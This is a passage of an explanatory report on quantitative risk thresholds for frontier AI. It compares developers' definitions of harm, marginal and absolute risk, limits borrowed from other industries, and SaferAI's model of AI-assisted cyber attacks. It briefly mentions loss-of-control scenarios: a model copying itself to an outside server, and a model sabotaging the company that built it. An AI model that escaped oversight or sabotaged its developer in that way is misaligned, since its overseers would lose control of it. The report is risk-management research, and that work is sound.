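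The unit of harm usually depends on the type of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures harm from cyber attacks in US dollars, while deaths are the more natural unit for biological weapons. A regulator that wanted one limit for both would need an exchange rate between dollars and deaths. Taken literally, developers' definitions of severe harm imply very different rates. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion implies $10 million per death. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, implies a figure closer to $100 million. The $20 billion cyber attack would be catastrophic by xAI's definition if it hit critical infrastructure, but not severe by OpenAI's.

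Other developers give no amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves numerical definitions to separate documents on legal compliance. California's law, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Meta lists "widespread economic damage" from automated fraud among its cyber thresholds, without saying how much damage that is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges a similar gap in how members describe a model's help to attackers. Several require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or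 "material", and each has to judge what the word means.

Loss of control is harder to define because it is an event that may lead to harm rather than a quantity of harm. A model that copied itself to an outside server for an hour and a model that nobody could ever shut down might both count, unless the definition separated them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a limit can apply to a dangerous event, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the number of deaths that would follow, but it is harder to say what probability is acceptable.

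A period of one year fits the business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A developer that counted only harm within twelve months of release would miss most of that risk. Koessler and colleagues also recommend deciding which kinds of causation count. For example, a rule might include attacks that people carry out with a model's help but exclude harm to workers whose jobs the model replaces.

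Which activities a risk limit covers matters because developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. A limit that applied only at release would not cover the theft of a model during training, or sabotage by a model inside the company that built it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that outsiders know little about how companies decide on internal use. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. This includes at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

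### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is all the risk that remains after safeguards. Its marginal risk is the difference from some baseline, and developers do not agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

A developer should not have to answer for cyber attacks that would have happened without AI, so some comparison with the risk without AI is reasonable. Koessler and colleagues therefore favour counting only the increase when AI worsens an existing risk. They would state the increase as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

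If the baseline includes other AI models, risk can build up unnoticed over successive releases. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the previous one, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each comparison shows only a small increase. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. Some European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe, which prevents the risk from rising from one system to the next.

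If a developer's baseline includes rivals' models, its own model can appear to add no risk. For example, five developers might offer equally capable models that together raise the yearly chance of an attack with 1,000 deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the chance would stay the same. Each developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together had tripled the risk.

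Anthropic defends taking rivals into account. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the February version, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still promises to analyse absolute risk and to acknowledge when it is significant. If it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must also compare itself with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision.

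Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers include the risk they expect from competitors' future systems in their baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that baseline, is still useful to a company deciding whether withdrawing its model would help anyone. A public limit has to be based on the industry's total risk, because a limit on marginal risk might never stop any company from releasing a model.

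### Numerical limits in nuclear power, aviation and insurance

Regulators in other industries have had to make the same choices, and their best-known limits are narrower than they sound.

| Limit | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Accidents that damage the core of one reactor | How much radiation escapes, how many people die, sabotage, accidents with stored fuel |
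| Aviation: catastrophic failure below 1 in a billion per flight hour | One type of failure in an aircraft's systems | All other types of failure, pilot error, attacks |
| European insurance: 99.5% solvency over one year | One insurer's ability to absorb its own losses | The size of the shortfall if it fails, uninsured losses, many insurers failing together |

American nuclear regulators decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, or of dying from cancer. Core damage is a more convenient stand-in, because engineers can estimate its likelihood without modelling the weather or an evacuation. But it is a poor measure of the harm from any single accident. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted but little radiation escaped. The core-damage limit of one accident per 10,000 years of operation also applies to each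 reactor separately, so 400 reactors that only just met it would have one such accident every 25 years on average.

The aviation limit came from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this into one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years, counting only one type of failure and assuming continuous flight. If all 100 types were at the limit, there would be a catastrophic event about every 1,140 aircraft-years.

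Since 2016, the Solvency II rules have required European insurers to meet the 99.5% standard, which means holding enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. British supervisors already used this level, which they associated with a BBB credit rating, towards the lower end of what investors consider safe. An insurer that only just met the standard every year would have an 18% chance of exhausting its capital within 40 years. Society can tolerate this because another company can often take over a failed insurer's policies, but there is no similar remedy for a pandemic.

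Authorities set very different limits for the same harm. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probabilities that different authorities accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten deaths and lowers the limit by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, so its limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion. Unlike a limit on expected loss, this kind of rule treats one huge disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths.

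### Two proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues want developers to use risk thresholds, the highest probabilities of defined harms that they will accept, to help set their capability thresholds. The developer first chooses the acceptable risk. It then models how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on for day-to-day decisions.

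The formula for misuse from the start of the report shows what this involves. Suppose the limit is 1 in 50,000 per year, one group attempts a biological attack every five years, and safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting help:

0.2 × 0.1 × (p₁ − p₀) ≤ 1 ÷ 50,000

p₁ − p₀ ≤ 0.001

The model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If there are two attempts a year instead, the limit falls to 0.01 points. An uplift study would need many thousands of participants to detect either effect, so the developer would have to infer from much easier tests whether its model exceeded the limit.

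Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine capability thresholds or release decisions on their own, but they want risk thresholds to inform both. Their main argument is that a limit on risk refers directly to harm to society, which may bring companies' decisions closer to what the public would accept. Committing to a limit in advance also prevents a company from seeing the estimate first and then declaring it acceptable, and a common unit helps it avoid unintentionally being stricter about biology than about cyber attacks. They warn that companies may respond to a fixed limit by producing artificially low estimates, as banks had reason to do with their capital models. Their suggested remedies include outside assessors and regulators who check the estimates. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds measure risk more directly than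 capability thresholds, but considers them harder to apply reliably.

The second proposal comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that developers' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, whereas the danger depends on several uncertain factors that affect one another. They propose modelling these factors with a Bayesian network. In their main example, phishing, the factors include how convincing the messages are, who sends them, how often defences catch them and how fast defenders adapt.

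A network with two factors illustrates the method. Suppose there is a 60% chance that criminals have a model that writes highly convincing messages. If they do, the chance that successful phishing doubles within a year is 30%, and otherwise it is 10%. The overall chance of a doubling is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22%. If investigators then confirm that criminals have such a model, the chance of a doubling rises to 30%. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If successful phishing does double, the probability that criminals have the model rises from 60% to 82% (0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.22).

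The network would let a developer update its estimate after each new test or incident and see which factor matters most. Jackson and colleagues concede that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that someone would have to keep revising the network. They offer no numerical limit. Their sample threshold is a shift in attackers' methods that outpaces defences or changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically, and they admit that it shares some of the vagueness they criticise. A network could give the probability of crossing that threshold, but people would still have to decide what probability is too high, which Jackson and colleagues call a "societal, not statistical, challenge".

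### Dividing an accepted risk among developers

Suppose society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-caused event with 1,000 or more deaths. If five developers share this risk equally, each may cause at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year, which is the limit in the table of verdicts. If all five use their full share and their routes to disaster are separate, the total is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Aviation regulators similarly divided an accepted rate of one accident in ten million hours among 100 types of failure.

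Each developer then has to divide its own share among different risks. If it gives equal parts to biological attacks, cyber attacks, loss of control and everything else, each gets 1 in 200,000. A single combined limit would be more flexible. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators used to set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million, which is roughly the same total but lets the operator accept more of one hazard and less of another. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to add them up. A company could therefore pass the test for every individual risk and still exceed its total share.

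Equal shares are simple but not obviously fair. When a sixth developer enters the market, everyone's share shrinks to 1 in 60,000, and a model that complied the day before may no longer comply. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest companies. Either kind of share is also hard to apply to interchangeable models. In the earlier example, five such models together added 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, twice what society accepts, but each company calculated its own marginal contribution as zero. A regulator could assign each company a fifth of the increase, or 1 in 25,000, which would put all five over their limit. Splitting the increase this way is a rule for sharing responsibility, and no measurement could show that it is the correct one.

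The starting figure is also fairly lenient. The survey that Koessler and colleagues cite includes a British transport limit that treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, although it covers a much narrower activity than a whole industry. The "1,000 or more" category also groups an event with a million deaths with one that has 1,000. Extending the Dutch rule to larger disasters would put the accepted chance of a million deaths at 1 in 10 billion per year, a limit that no developer could currently show it met.

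### Who sets the figure, and whether benefits count

Aviation authorities, not aircraft manufacturers, decide how often a catastrophic failure may occur. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set such limits for AI too, because regulators have more legitimacy and companies do not bear most of the harm. They want companies to set their own limits until regulators act. Jackson and colleagues say that the people exposed to AI-enabled cyber attacks have mostly not chosen the risk, and that public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards. Anthropic says that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the officer who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy make the final decision in most cases.

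To set a limit, a regulator could look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or copy a limit from another industry. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied, which may be why a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for an individual appears in so many rules. Copying is quick, but a limit that suits a chemical plant may be too strict or too lax for a technology with very different benefits. A third option is to weigh costs and benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenues to estimate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied that ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

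Few people would ignore benefits altogether, so the dispute is mainly about when to count them. Koessler and colleagues would count them when setting the limit. Anthropic counts them in each risk report, by explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has found. This lets the company treat a model that speeds up medical research differently from one that does not. But the company could also raise the level of risk it accepts to match whatever it estimates, and it profits from deciding that the benefits justify the risks.

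British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise, with a maximum risk that applies however large the benefits and room for judgement below it.

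Benefits are easiest to count when they reduce the same kind of harm that the model could cause. For example, a limit on total cyber damage can include both the damage a model helps attackers cause and the damage it helps defenders prevent. Trade-offs between different kinds of harm are harder. A model might save 5,000 lives a year through better medicine but have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Its expected death toll would be 1,000 a year, so on average it would save more people than it killed. Many people would still reject that trade-off, particularly if the people at risk were not the patients who benefited.

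## Modelling the damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks

A limit on cyber damage is of little use unless the developer can estimate how much damage its models would cause. In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts at such an estimate, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyber attack and estimated how much AI adds to the yearly losses from each. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, so for now the work matters more as a trial of the method than as a forecast.

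### Four factors that multiply

The method divides the yearly loss from one type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Imagine 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $0.5 million, the expected loss is:

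100 × 20 × 0.01 × $0.5m = $10m a year

Now suppose that an AI model attracts 30% more groups, lets each make 50% more attempts, doubles the success rate and makes each success 20% more damaging:

130 × 30 × 0.02 × $0.6m = $46.8m a year

No factor has more than doubled, but the expected loss is almost 4.7 times as high. A developer that assessed the four changes separately could judge each one modest and miss their combined effect.

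The split also shows what kind of help attackers get. In this example, the number of attempts rises by a factor of 1.95 (1.3 × 1.5), which SaferAI calls volume uplift, and the success rate doubles, which it calls efficacy uplift. SaferAI divides the overall increase among the factors by comparing their logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2 is 45% of the logarithm of the overall factor, 4.68, so the higher success rate accounts for 45% of the increase. The extra attempts per group account for 26%, the extra groups for 17% and the greater damage for 12%.

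FAIR multiplies similar factors, but to estimate the losses of a single organisation. SaferAI estimates the losses of all victims of a type of attack worldwide, which is closer to what a developer or regulator needs to know.

### Choosing the attacks and setting a baseline

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. SaferAI defines each one by an attacker, a target and a method of attack. It grades attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies, taken from the American research organisation RAND. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method, count 560 possible combinations. With four cyber security experts, they cut these to nine by removing combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

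| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Stealing passwords to sell |
| Organised criminal group | Banks and online businesses | Flooding services with traffic |
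| Organised criminal group | Small companies | Ransomware |
| Organised criminal group | Large companies | Ransomware |
| Highly capable institution | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| Highly capable institution | Large power company | Sabotage |
| Leading state agency | Defence contractor | Espionage |

Because SaferAI left out attacks where it expected little uplift, the share of its scenarios in which AI raises losses cannot be used to estimate the share of all cyber attacks that AI makes more damaging. The list is also weighted towards familiar crimes. Experts suggested stranger possibilities, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with self-spreading software, but SaferAI judged that these would make up only a small part of the risk over the following year.

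The second step is to divide each scenario into the four factors, and the probability of success into stages. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. The model includes a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. For ransomware against a small company, the stages include getting into the network, running malicious code, gaining wider permissions, spreading to other machines and disabling systems.

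The third step is to estimate the baseline, the losses that would occur if attackers made no effective use of AI. SaferAI took figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had an expert review each model. In the small-company ransomware model, experienced criminals without AI have a 60% chance of getting in. Their chances at the next four stages, each assuming success at the one before, are 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%. Together these give:

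0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 ≈ 11%

Even an AI that guaranteed success at all five stages could therefore raise this probability only about ninefold. The numbers of attackers and attempts have no such ceiling, which is one reason experts disagree more about them.

Victims often conceal attacks and criminals rarely report their failures, so even the baseline without AI is uncertain. SaferAI tested its review process by giving one expert a model in which it had falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a single reviewer who catches planted errors may still accept a plausible figure that is wrong by half. Most of the data comes from the two or three years before the study, so if some criminals were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low.

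### From test scores to expert estimates

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI considered more than 20 cyber security benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and selected two that current models were far from completing. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI assigned one of the two benchmarks to each factor that AI might change.

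The fifth step is to ask experts what a given score would mean for real attacks. For example, if a criminal group had full access to an AI model that could reliably solve a certain BountyBench task and all easier ones, how likely would the group be to get into a small company's network? SaferAI repeats the question for harder and harder tasks, which produces a curve relating test performance to each factor. A developer could then use the curve to estimate the factor from a new model's score without consulting the experts again.

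Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, which has ten factors with five capability levels each. Each expert therefore gave 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others, and revised them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. At that price, all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, which any frontier AI developer could afford, but recruiting enough people who understand both AI and cyber crime would be harder.

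For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different specialisms. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Almost all of the study's findings about differences between scenarios therefore depend on a language model's judgement.

### Combining the estimates in a Bayesian network

The last step is to combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, the tool that Jackson and colleagues proposed for phishing. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows that cannot form a loop. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the state of the first. The modeller specifies those probabilities.

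A modeller saves a great deal of work by leaving out arrows. The modeller needs 1,023 probabilities to describe ten yes-or-no events that could all affect one another. If the first event depends on nothing and each of the others depends directly on only one other event, the modeller needs just 19 probabilities, one for the first event and two for each of the other nine.

In SaferAI's network, the benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the attempts, the attack stages and the damage. Each stage also depends on the one before it. If B is the benchmark score, the probability that a three-stage attack succeeds is:

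P(success) = P(stage 1 | B) × P(stage 2 | stage 1, B) × P(stage 3 | stage 2, B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of completing stage 2 given success at stage 1 and a model with score B. SaferAI assumes that the attack ends if a stage fails, so it never asks what happens after that. This makes the experts' task manageable, but it means that the network cannot work backwards from an attack to its likely causes, as the phishing network in the previous section could. It can still estimate the overall chance of success.

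Some stages involve more than one technique. Suppose one technique works 30% of the time and another 20%, independently of each other. If the attacker needs both, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06, or 44%. If the attacker must commit to one, and picks the first technique 60% of the time, it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 26%. The modeller has to know which situation applies, since the same two estimates can produce 6% or 44%.

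SaferAI then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For each draw, it selects one expert at random and samples a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. Using one expert per draw preserves some of the correlation between estimates of different factors, since someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more attempts.

The simulation produces a range of estimates for the average yearly loss, but does not show how much losses would vary from year to year. For ransomware, with many attacks a year, the range of yearly losses may be fairly similar to the range of estimates for the average, unless a few attacks are enormous. For sabotage of a power grid, which might happen once in decades, the two ranges would be completely different. Murray and colleagues want to use the method to estimate the probability that a year's damage exceeds some amount, but for that they would also have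 to simulate the number and size of attacks in each year, as banks did for operational losses. They acknowledge that the current version probably underestimates risks with very large, rare losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

### What the nine models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems that SaferAI treated as the state of the art in 2025 raised the expected loss. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI could help them research their victims and write personal messages. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading state agencies. The estimated losses were higher than with the AI of 2025 in what SaferAI calls the saturated setting, which assumes a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in SaferAI's selection.

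The two decreases are probably not evidence that AI protects anyone. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline often had a wide range with a long upper tail, and the simulated experts replaced it with a narrower, more symmetrical one. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

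average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the most likely damage is $1 million and the range is $0.1 million to $10 million, the average is $2.35 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average falls to about $1.08 million. The expected loss more than halves, although nobody has argued that a typical attack would do less damage. The same error could hide part of the increase in the other scenarios that relied on simulated experts.

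No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts, criminals who attack more often also need more infrastructure and run a greater risk of getting caught. SaferAI found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets, and the evidence for attacks on power companies was mixed.

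Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared directly. The simulated estimates of the probabilities of completing attack stages were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it would have been. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was much larger than the simulated one, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

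Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but all five were versions of the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that it could solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every capability level.

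The human experts disagreed partly about how crime works. Several doubted that better technical help would create many new ransomware attackers, because newcomers also need a reputation and the trust of established gangs. Others thought AI might let people operate without a gang, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. They also disagreed about whether a model that is excellent at hacking would also be better at negotiating a ransom. A rating of "medium" would have concealed these disputes, so here the exercise supports the argument that giving numerical estimates helps people find where they disagree.

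As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' estimates of the number of attackers and of the damage became more spread out, and the distribution of the total loss developed a longer upper tail. The average loss was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high estimates determined much of it. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not grow with capability in this way. A developer that relied on simulated experts to save money would get a lower estimate and less warning of how wrong it might be.

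### Linked factors, fixed defences and open access

SaferAI treats the number of attackers, the success rate and the damage as independent once it has set the benchmark score and chosen an expert, which can make a result look far more certain than it is. In the invented example, suppose analysts are 90% confident that each of the four factors with AI is within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate, with lognormal errors. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the 90% range for the yearly loss is about $21 million to $105 million. If all four errors have a common cause, such as a general misjudgement of how useful AI is to criminals, they move together and the range is $9 million to $237 million.

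The factors also influence one another. In the example, the average damage per attempt rises from $5,000 to $12,000. If criminals' takings grow in proportion, each attempt becomes 2.4 times as profitable, which would probably attract more groups than the 30% assumed. An expert could allow for this when estimating the number of attackers, but the network does not require it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that later versions could model such links, although experts would then also have to estimate how strong the links are.

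SaferAI's models keep defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible for the first months after a new model appears, particularly at small companies that rarely update their systems, but much less plausible over several years, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. If security teams in the example reduced the success rate from 2% to 1.2%, the expected loss would fall from $46.8 million to $28.1 million. A method that leaves out defenders' responses cannot show whether releasing a model would reduce cyber damage overall.

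The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, either because they can bypass the safeguards or because they use a model that anyone can download and modify. This means s is zero in the misuse formula. SaferAI considered this reasonable in 2025, when people could still bypass the safeguards on even the leading models, and notes that an extra factor for access would be easy to add. Without that factor, the results apply only if every attacker in the scenario has AI of a certain ability. They do not show how much of the harm would come from one company's model, which a developer has to estimate when deciding on a release.

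The two benchmarks are another weakness, because neither tests the ability to deceive people. Phishing had the largest estimated uplift of any scenario, and that estimate relies on simulated experts and on benchmarks that have little to do with the crime.

Even for technical stages, converting a test result into a capability level takes some improvisation. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI could use came from an OpenAI system with five solved tasks. SaferAI had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The human experts had considered fewer tasks, so SaferAI used a substitute task for their estimates, which it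 ranks 13th in one passage and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the substitute was harder than the 14 tasks the system was treated as able to solve. Outsiders can find such problems only because SaferAI published its workings.

### Checking the models against real attacks

SaferAI has not yet validated its models against records of cyber incidents. A good test would be to publish a prediction and see whether it comes true. One of the ransomware models, for example, implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cyber crime to notice. They also want to predict the results of uplift studies before anyone runs them.

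Even if attacks increased as a risk model predicted, it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause, because criminal gangs, defences and policing change at the same time as AI models. Predictions of large increases are easier to refute than predictions of small ones. If a risk model forecast a tenfold rise in damage and losses remained flat, the model would clearly be wrong, but a 30% rise could be hard to distinguish from normal variation between years.

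Incident data could also correct the estimates gradually. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's judgement the weight of a certain number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack stage at 20%, and the modeller treats this as two successes in ten attempts. If investigators then record 16 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. The original judgement matters less as real cases accumulate. This works only if investigators also hear about failed attempts, which victims are least likely to notice or report.

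Jackson and colleagues would also test whether a network could have predicted known attacks. They describe two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The first case fits SaferAI's finding that AI helps small-time criminals, but the second does not fit easily with its estimate that the AI of 2025 reduced the expected loss from state espionage. One campaign cannot refute that estimate, because SaferAI modelled a specific attack on a defence contractor and the group may have been less capable than the agency in the scenario. But the campaign and the statistical problem described above are together a good reason to doubt the decrease.

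### How quickly the 2025 setting went out of date

The "state of the art" setting was probably too low from the start. SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025, but it had no BountyBench results for the newest models, so it relied on a system built on OpenAI's older o3 model. For Cybench, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 tasks. SaferAI represented this level to the simulated experts with a puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 43 minutes. The human experts had considered fewer puzzles, and the closest match among those had taken 11 minutes.

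By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. In the definition reproduced by Jackson and colleagues, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This is far harder than an 11-minute puzzle. A developer using SaferAI's work now should start from the saturated setting, though even that may be too low. The experts were least certain about this setting, and the curves end there. Once a model can solve every task on a benchmark, a more capable successor would get the same score, so someone has to choose harder tests and ask the experts again.

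SaferAI has released the code for its simulated experts and promised to publish all nine models in full. It has begun helping AI safety institutes and the European Commission develop their own risk models, and is applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Murray and colleagues expected the method to suit loss of control as well, although they noted that a danger that exists only because of AI has no ordinary baseline. SaferAI has since chosen a more qualitative approach for loss of control.

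## Asking experts for probabilities when records are missing

Developers have to choose safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics before there are any records of such epidemics. When analysts have no records from which to estimate a probability, they ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining the specialists' estimates. Nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization and the scientists who monitored the volcano on Montserrat have used it, and SaferAI used it for one of its ransomware scenarios.

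### How to run an elicitation

The organiser starts by choosing experts who know different parts of the problem. Estimating the risk of bioterrorism requires knowledge of laboratory work, terrorists' motives and AI, and few people have all three. Inviting whoever is easiest to reach saves time but can fill the panel with people who already share the organiser's views.

The questions have to be exact enough that two people with the same beliefs would give the same answer. "How likely is a serious AI-enabled cyber attack?" is too vague, because one expert may be thinking of an attack on a hospital and another of an attack on a national power grid. A better question is "What is the probability that at least one computer worm causes more than $10 billion in damage worldwide during 2026, assuming that AI does not improve further?" Organisers usually try out their questions on a few people first,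 since even careful wording can be ambiguous.

Each expert then answers alone, because hearing another expert's number first would shift their own estimate towards it (anchoring). For an uncertain quantity, experts usually give a low, a middle and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) and explain their reasons.

Next, the experts see one another's estimates and reasons, often without names, and discuss them. They don't have to agree. The discussion can reveal that someone misread the question or knows a fact the others missed. Afterwards, everyone privately revises their estimates. In the Delphi method, the experts exchange anonymous written comments over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used, they talk to each other between two rounds of estimates.

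The last step is to combine the answers, and a careless method can produce a bad estimate from good answers. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) use this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* to argue for averaging the experts' whole probability distributions instead, which spreads the result between 0 and 11. In a real case they describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined distribution was close to 200.

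When combining experts' probabilities for a single event, the main choice is between the median and the mean. If five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. The median limits the effect of one eccentric answer. The mean is the better guide to expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be right, but here it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. Most studies of AI risk report medians, so readers should also check how widely the individual answers vary.

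### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to give better forecasters more influence. The organiser asks each expert the questions of interest, plus ten or more questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert receives a calibration score and an information score, which together determine the expert's weight.

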